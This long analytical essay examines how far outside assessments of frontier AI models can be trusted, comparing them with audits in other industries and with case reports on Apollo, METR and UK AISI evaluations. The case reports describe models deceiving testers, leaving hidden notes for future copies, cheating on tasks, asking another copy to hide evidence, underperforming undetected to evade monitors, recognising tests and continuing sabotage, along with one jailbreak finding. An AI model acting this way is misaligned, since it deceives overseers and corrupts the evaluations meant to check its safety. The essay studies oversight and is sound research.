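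A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could have foreseen that, but the auditors were supposed to check whether workers could get out of a burning building. The case does not show why they failed. They may have been careless or lenient, or managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit. The certificate would have looked the same to outsiders in each case.

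### Withheld reviews and missing audits

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but they sometimes withhold one they expect critics to dislike. If audiences understood this, withholding a film would gain the studio nothing. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) compared 1,303 widely released films and found that withheld ones earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than otherwise similar films.

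A companion paper, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, covers 1,414 films from 2000 to 2009, of which studios withheld 163. Critics eventually ranked the withheld films an average of 32 percentile points below the others. Viewers rated the withheld films lower than the critics' scores would predict, which is consistent with viewers having expected better films. The share of films withheld rose from about 6% before 2006 to about 18% afterwards. The apparent gain in opening-weekend revenue from withholding also rose, from about 6%, which could be chance, to about 35%.

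Studios may choose to withhold films whose audiences ignore critics anyway. Withheld films were more often horror or suspense, for example. The researchers allowed for genre, budget, advertising and many other factors, but they warn that they have not shown that withholding a film causes it to earn more. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found no gain in foreign markets or DVD sales, where customers would usually have had time to see the reviews, which suggests that withholding may have an effect of its own.

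When a studio withholds a film from critics before its release, filmgoers do not seem to lower their expectations enough, even though they see new releases every week and reviews of the withheld film appear within days. Readers of AI safety reports lack this feedback.

New York City has tried to prevent this kind of silence by law. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year, and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

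The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, and one that uses no such tool has nothing to post. Students may also have missed some reports, though job applicants could miss them just as easily. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Employers with something to hide therefore look the same as those with nothing to report, as in Dye's model of companies with undisclosed news.

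The posted audits gave impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination, and almost all the published ratios were above that. Most hiring tools may be that fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

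The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A requirement to publish has little effect if the officials enforcing it cannot tell which companies it covers.

### Where certification has worked better

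Testing of electrical products has a stronger reputation, even though manufacturers pay for it. Underwriters Laboratories, now UL Solutions, began testing in Chicago in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. Its mark became a common condition for selling electrical goods in the United States. The number of fires this prevented is hard to estimate because wiring, materials and building codes improved over the same period. But several features of the system address the weaknesses found in the other fields.

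The insurers who supported the laboratory lost money when a product it had approved caught fire, so they had a direct interest in strict tests. The standards are public and specific, and another laboratory can buy the same product and repeat the test. Inspectors make unannounced visits to factories to check that the goods still match the sample that passed. The federal workplace safety agency recognises testing laboratories, requires them to be independent of the manufacturers they serve, and can withdraw its recognition.

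A laboratory of this kind also has many clients, so losing one matters less than losing its reputation. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with product testing laboratories under carefully controlled terms, and believe AI developers could do the same. Payment by the manufacturer seems tolerable when someone else bears the cost of a false pass and can cheaply check the result.

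### What carries over to AI

The studies of other industries depended on large numbers of inspections and, in most cases, on outcomes that eventually became known.

| Field | Who usually pays the assessor | What can expose a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | The borrower | A default, often years later |
| Vehicle emissions | The driver, at a fixed price | A covert check or a second test |
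| Factory conditions | The brand or the supplier | A later audit or an accident |
| Films | The critic's publication | Seeing the film |
| Electrical products | The manufacturer | A repeat test, a recall or a fire |
| Frontier AI models | Donors, governments or the developer | A repeat assessment, a leak or an incident |

Small biases can be detected only in large samples. An analyst would need about a million tests from each of two garages to tell reliably that one passes 93.0% of cars and the other 93.1%. Detecting the effect of supplier payment in factory audits would take about 1,400 audits paid for by suppliers and 1,400 paid for by others, if the analyst could not compare audits of the same factory. METR lists fifteen reports on its assessments of AI models. Every AI assessor could have a bias as large as those found in other industries, and nobody would be able to prove it from their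 verdicts.

Large differences between assessors would be easier to detect if it were known which models are unsafe. About a dozen unsafe models would usually be enough to distinguish an assessor that approves 20% of them from one that approves 80%. Some of these could be models with planted faults.

An AI assessor looking for deception has much more discretion than an emissions tester or a factory auditor, because there is no agreed test for deception. An emissions test has a defined pass mark, and a factory auditor can record whether an exit was locked. In New York, competition affected verdicts mainly where the rules left room for manipulation. If AI assessment works the same way, the bias could be larger than in emissions testing, though no study has measured it.

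AI models also change faster than most of the things that inspectors certify. New York drivers have their cars tested each year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. If a model later causes harm, an assessor who missed the problem can blame an update.

AI assessors also depend on far fewer clients than garages do. A garage can survive losing a driver, yet garages still became more lenient when drivers could go elsewhere. But almost nobody reads a garage's test reports, while rivals, journalists and critics examine METR's reports line by line. These readers can find weak reasoning in a report, but they can't see that the assessor chose not to run a test.

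Smaller failures could provide some of the missing evidence. Outsiders often find ways around a model's safeguards soon after its release, and readers can check each discovery against what assessors had said about those safeguards. If assessors published predictions in advance, such as how long an expert would need to defeat a particular safeguard, readers could begin to score them within months. An assessor that scored well might still be poor at judging catastrophic risks, but repeated low scores would help readers identify a poor assessor before a catastrophe.

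## Case reports: tests before a model's release

There are too few AI assessments to measure assessors' bias statistically, so most of the evidence has to come from individual cases. The best documented are tests by outsiders shortly before a developer releases a model. These tests differ in how long the assessor had, which version of the model it tested, who could change its report, and what the developer did with the findings.

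### From GPT-4 to regular early access

OpenAI gave ARC Evals, the group that became METR, early access to GPT-4 before launching the model in March 2023. The group tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI described the tests in GPT-4's system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes alongside it. ARC Evals could not train the model further and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

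Little outside testing followed for more than a year. METR lists no report on any model between March 2023 and August 2024. In the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind was the only developer publicly known to have recently given outside evaluators early access. It let a few groups use a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and turn its safety filters down or off.

Early access then became routine at the largest American developers. By 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had separate entries for tests by the US and British government institutes, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular.

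### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through development, for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

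Anthropic published this advice in its system card and agreed that the behaviour was highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a business customer can give a model, and most of Apollo's scenarios used one that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic then found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and made several changes to the training.

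Anthropic released the final model without results from Apollo's tests on it. It believed, from similar scenarios of its own, that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. So only Anthropic vouched for the fix to the fault Apollo had found. Repeating Apollo's tests would probably have taken much less work than designing them, and would have shown whether the changes worked on the scenarios that had caused alarm.

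The case is good evidence that Apollo could report bad news about a client, and that Anthropic would publish it. It is little evidence of whether the released model was safe. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside group had advised against deploying an early version, and a reader who knew only that could easily have thought the advice applied to the released model.

Assessors also disagree about how much such tests prove. METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misbehaviour when it studied four AI companies (*Progress Report*, 2026). Anthropic likewise pointed to artificial details in Apollo's scenarios, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.". But such details are a weaker objection when models are compared in the same scenarios, and Anthropic's concern was the sharp increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7.

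### GPT-5 and the developer's assurances

In the summer of 2025, METR evaluated whether GPT-5 or slightly improved successors could automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. It concluded that both were unlikely. Besides testing the model's abilities, METR tried to establish that its results were not misleading.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) summarises two sources of evidence about GPT-5. An AI monitor read the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The monitor also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters that METR could not observe from outside.

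METR published a summary of the equivalent answers when it tested a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

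The conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI's honesty and on how much its staff knew. If a conclusion relied on five such assurances, each independently 97% likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be about 86%. Specific written answers are still better evidence than a general promise of safety, because an employee who knows that an answer is false can point to it.

That advantage depends on other people seeing the wording. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a public comment that the GPT-5 report left out the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on August 1, six days before the public report came out. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. But an OpenAI employee outside the project could not have checked an assurance without knowing its exact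 wording.

METR also made a testable prediction in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for this model, and projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours by April 2026 if the trend held. METR's estimate for the later GPT-5.4 was about 6 hours, well within that limit. This is some evidence for the forecast, though the limit was also meant to cover models that OpenAI had not released.

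### What OpenAI changed for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to see whether an attacker could make it dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking, and asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that a review suited this case better than independent tests, because few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such experiments.

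OpenAI required recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, to involve additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and to be feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, but METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

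| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Ways to reduce the risk | 1 | 0 |

Some of the changes affected ProtocolQA, one of four biology tests. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three, so ProtocolQA could decide whether OpenAI treated a new model as highly capable. After METR asked for more checks on the test, OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores and ran all the models again. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely, which made its imitation of an attacker more realistic.

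OpenAI fully met all but one of METR's urgent requests. The exception was a request for clear criteria for calling a model "High" capability, the level that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. METR could therefore help improve the measurements without knowing what result would have changed OpenAI's decision.

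OpenAI also asked METR to remove one passage from its public review. The passage, in METR's discussion of the thresholds, mentioned differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR called the removal a material edit but did not change its conclusions. An ordinary confidentiality rule can thus remove information that readers would want, in this case about how OpenAI's account changed after outsiders questioned it.

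### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's updated answers to questions about its internal practices. METR had deeper access than ARC Evals had to GPT-4, but it could not produce a capability figure it considered robust.

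The reason was that Sol cheated, exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tests can reliably measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

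How cheating was treated had mattered much less for earlier OpenAI models. The GPT-5.4 figures are from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and the others are from METR's reports.

| Model | Time horizon if cheating counts as failure | If cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours | About 13 hours |
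| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11 hours | More than 270 hours |

As a result, one judgement by the assessor can now change the estimate by a factor of more than 20. In other industries, inspectors' bias tends to grow where the rules leave them more discretion. METR's usual rule gives the lowest of the three figures for Sol, so a reader who saw only that figure might have underestimated the model. METR guarded against this by publishing all three figures without endorsing any of them.

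METR still judged, from other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's verdict supports OpenAI's broad conclusion but doesn't confirm that Sol fell below "High".

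OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch and report such incidents would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But monitors may miss skilful deception even if they catch the clumsy kind. METR acknowledged this, and warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

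That warning soon became relevant with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that the new model was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. These results weaken the argument METR had made about Sol, though they don't show that Astra deceives anyone in normal use.

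### Assessors who gave no verdict

In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, two days apart. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published a summary, which Apollo co-wrote, stating that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

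The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined the same model and did report results. It spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot would sabotage safety research, and found no instance of it. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time. The earlier models scored 62% and 72%, and guessing would give 50%. At least in this set of tasks, Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. The institute warned that this could make its results misleading.

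If a model can tell when it is being tested, a pass can provide almost no evidence that it is safe. In the earlier examples, the strict assessor's approval raises a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 80% to 95%. But suppose an unsafe model had a 50% chance of recognising the assessment, and would then behave like a safe one. Approval would raise the reader's confidence only to about 87%, or to 81% if the chance of recognition were 90%. A reader who didn't know that the model might recognise the assessment would still be 95% confident.

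A refusal with stated reasons, such as Apollo's, corrects this mistake. It gives readers almost no direct evidence about whether the model is safe, but it shows that a pass from similar tests would deserve little trust. Like METR's published criticisms, it also makes the assessor's later approvals somewhat more credible, because Apollo could have published "no egregious misalignment found", which was true and would have pleased most clients. The explanation is essential because without it readers could not tell whether the assessor had run out of time, fallen out with the developer or found something alarming.

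Apollo's later test of GPT-5.5 is an example of the alternative, publishing a result with a warning. The model had reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered essentially every question correctly, so there was little sign that it underperformed deliberately. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo saw moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to answer honestly, which makes the high scores less reassuring.

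Later tests can also reveal behaviour that a first assessment did not cover. When the UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, Opus 4.6 actively did so 3% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7%. The institute still found no unprompted sabotage in any of the models it tested. Its earlier three-day test was not enough evidence to clear Opus 4.6 of sabotage in general.

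Sometimes an assessor cannot give a verdict because it could not test the finished product. The UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single method that defeated the model's safeguards across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI provided. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its own attack campaigns confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified serious jailbreak of this kind. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration. As with Claude Opus 4, the developer itself vouched for the fix to a fault that outsiders had found. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. In its playbook about a month later, OpenAI described the jailbreak as a lesson in how to design tests, but did not mention that the institute could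 not check the fix.

### Time, access and approval

Assessors had very different material to work with in the main engagements. In each one, the developer either published the findings itself or had to approve what the assessor published.

| Model and assessor | Time | What the assessor saw | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Apollo | Not stated in the system card | An early snapshot | In Anthropic's system card |
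| gpt-oss-120b, METR and others | Several weeks | A draft paper, details of training data and test transcripts | METR's post needed OpenAI's approval |
| GPT-5, METR | Interim report six days before the public one | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's assurances | METR's report needed OpenAI's approval |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | Three working days | An early snapshot | In Anthropic's system card |
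| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo | Ended after preliminary tests | Two early versions | In Anthropic's system card, co-written by Apollo |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Not stated in METR's report | The final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning and OpenAI's assurances | METR's report needed OpenAI's approval |

Some earlier exercises lasted much longer than three working days. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. A specialist team with ready-made tests may still do more in days than a large group of part-time volunteers or contractors can in months. But those tests are less informative when the model recognises them, as Opus 4.6 did with Apollo's.

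Tests that are short or use little computing power can also underestimate what a model can do. When the UK AISI raised the computing budget for a set of hacking exercises tenfold, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI cites this result in its playbook and recommends that evaluators describe such scores as lower bounds. It also now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through its own coding tool, Codex. This should reduce accidental underestimates, but it also makes evaluators more reliant on the developer's advice about how to test its models.

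Developers can reply that longer testing delays useful products. At the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, then more widely in July 2026. OpenAI argued that such restricted access should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. This argument has some merit when a model turns out to be safe, but it does not justify giving an assessor the model only days before a launch that the developer has planned for months.

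METR prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to assessments tied to launches. Its 2026 progress report describes them as much more promising for risks from misaligned models, which can arise while a company uses a model internally. METR's report on Sol adds that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading a company's monitors. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

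OpenAI has published more than most developers about the terms it offers outside assessors. It offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. That rule removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an assessor may still want to be hired again. OpenAI also reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It says that for its red-team campaigns it defines the scope, selects the members, decides which models they can use and sets the format of their final reports.

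In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt lifts the restriction on academic publications about a model's public version, and another requires written approval before any publication. Under these terms, a finding like Apollo's about Claude Opus 4 would clearly have needed permission to be published, because it concerned a snapshot that never became public.

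METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its report on Sol only to protect confidential information, and METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and for that reason asked them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some of this control has a legitimate purpose. OpenAI has reported that Irregular misconfigured a test environment for hacking exercises, so models meant to be isolated could reach the public internet. A developer that gives outsiders a dangerous model without its safeguards has good reason to set security conditions on how they run it, but it can do that without a right to approve their conclusions.

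### Tests the public does not hear about

All these cases are public because a developer or an assessor chose to disclose them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published companies' answers to a survey about their practices. OpenAI named several of its outside testers and said it reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". In another answer, a company said it had used outside organisations for evaluation but preferred not to identify them, so readers cannot look for missing reports from those organisations.

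Assessors' own lists are incomplete too. METR's 2025 progress report mentions evaluations of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, but METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for any of them, or for GPT-5.4. METR may have tested some of these models only after their release, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything. Even so, the number of published reports can't be taken as the number of tests.

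Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings about models they release. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files beyond that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's system card for that model included a finding by the UK AISI that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task, including by carrying out simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the institute had made the limits explicit.

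Other published findings mainly rank a model against its predecessors. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the UK AISI's judgment that Opus 5's hacking ability is broadly similar to that of Claude Mythos 5 but modestly worse. This comparison is useful to someone who already knows how dangerous Mythos 5 is, but it does not establish whether either model is safe to release.

These disclosures make it less likely that developers suppress every bad result, but they don't show how many bad results developers do suppress. If a developer disclosed 90% of favourable findings and 45% of unfavourable ones, and assessors produced equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the published findings would be favourable. Readers would still see plenty of criticism and might conclude that the developer was hiding nothing. A public register of assessments would rule out such selective disclosure only if it included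 engagements that ended without a result, such as Apollo's work on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed in a single paragraph.

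## Outside reviews of developers' own risk reports

Testing a finished model mainly shows what the model does, while reviewing a risk report also shows why the developer thinks the model is safe and lets the reviewer object to particular steps in the argument. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, studied the AI agents that four companies use internally, and spent eleven weeks measuring the pace of research at Anthropic. These engagements are the best-documented series of sign-offs in AI, because METR has usually published something about its access and terms along with its verdict.

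| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, internal documents and interviews | Risk is low, though some of the reasoning may be overconfident | Anthropic fixed many faults before publication |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak | Anthropic sent METR a revised version |
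| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | The report and some non-public evidence | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish it | Anthropic prepared changes to the report |
| 2026 | Rogue AI agents inside four companies | Internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information | Small rogue deployments are plausible, highly robust ones are not | The companies' comments led to minor edits |
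| November 2026 | Automated research by Anthropic's models of July 15 | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold | Anthropic later stated that it had met its threshold, on other grounds |
| November 2026 | The pace of Anthropic's research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Models are improving about twice as fast as before | Anthropic cut most of the key evidence and broadly agreed with the conclusions |

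In October 2026, METR also published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. This was the lighter review, based only on the report's internal version.

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic's first report of this kind argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding back doors in code or poisoning its successors' training data. The argument relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

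METR received the full report, a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds. The reviewers also interviewed key employees. They asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

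METR agreed that the risk was low and accepted the conclusion on each of the nine pathways, but it only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that a model might act on harmful inclinations without reasoning about them in writing, which Anthropic's tests could miss. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

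Some of METR's smaller objections needed no testing. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that such a model might prefer to avoid notice and wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of its limited ability, which METR considered barely evidence.

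The review depended on Anthropic's good faith. METR asked the company to complete an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5, but could publish only the questions. METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. If Anthropic had hidden a worrying result and kept its answers consistent with the omission, METR would probably not have found out.

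Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the risk report. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced its interests against the public's, and whether they affected any point of disagreement. It found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about how Opus 4 compared with earlier models, and the final report described what the company had shared. This gave readers a useful check on the redactions, though it was easy for Anthropic to accept when it had little to redact.

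An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had since corrected its report. The corrections improved the argument but made it harder to see how well Anthropic reasons without help. Anthropic's first draft would be a better guide to whether to trust a later report that no outsider had reviewed.

METR dealt with this problem in its next review, which covered two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026. METR published a separate review of each version and advised readers to rely on the first review, which assessed the report as METR had originally received it.

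METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. In addition to what the company provided, METR (2026) lists among its evidence its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased tests.

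METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody deciding whether to release the model could have had this evidence. It is also weak evidence about a danger that seldom becomes visible. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of causing a noticeable incident in its first weeks, seeing no incident would raise a reader's confidence that the model was safe from 80% to only about 83%.

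### A conclusion without adequate support

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

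Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

That miscount probably mattered less than the sample size. If 14% of employees would have answered yes to a question, a random sample of 20 would still produce only "no" answers about 5% of the time. With a sample of 19, the chance would be about 6%, so one miscounted answer would hardly change what such a survey showed. But the miscount suggests that Anthropic had not checked its figures carefully, and a reader of the public report could not have discovered the error.

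METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether it could greatly speed research up while people still did part of the work. Such acceleration could also be dangerous. Six months later, METR found substantial acceleration of this kind inside Anthropic.

The May review also shows how a developer can avoid scrutiny, even unintentionally, by leaving out of its report sensitive material that it might otherwise have to justify redacting. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

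### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, using information gathered between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

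METR notes that earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval. This time it sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits and additions in response.

But the companies had a lot of control before that stage. Each could drop out without an announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information, and it could redact or anonymise any of that information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some of the detail that supported its main claims was removed without readers being told.

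METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for four rivals to take part, but it left the report less useful to a customer choosing between their models or a government deciding which company to inspect first. If one company had much weaker safeguards than the others, a verdict on the whole group would hurt the reputations of all four.

METR admitted that it sometimes held back unflattering claims. These claims were weak and marginal, and a careful author would often have cut them anyway, but METR may have demanded better evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. Readers cannot check this because the omitted claims were not published. METR stood by its conclusions but warned that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability.

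### Anthropic's pledge and the new terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. In a passage that Gyges quotes from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that the evaluators verify safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its rivals.

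Anthropic then said that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. They also need independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

METR is funded by donations, so it meets the condition of financial independence more easily than that of operational independence. It depends on developers for access, which is a form of operational dependence that almost any embedded evaluator would share.

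The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms for the six METR employees who began work in October. Anthropic gave them laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, and it encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic has no veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

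METR published its approach to working with AI companies on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR cites that approach as the basis for its rights to disclose cuts and how much they matter to its findings. METR also has a policy of disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

These rights prevent a developer from passing off a heavily cut assessment as complete, but they don't let the public repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what the six METR employees saw there, whereas Gujarat's colleges could repeat an auditor's measurements.

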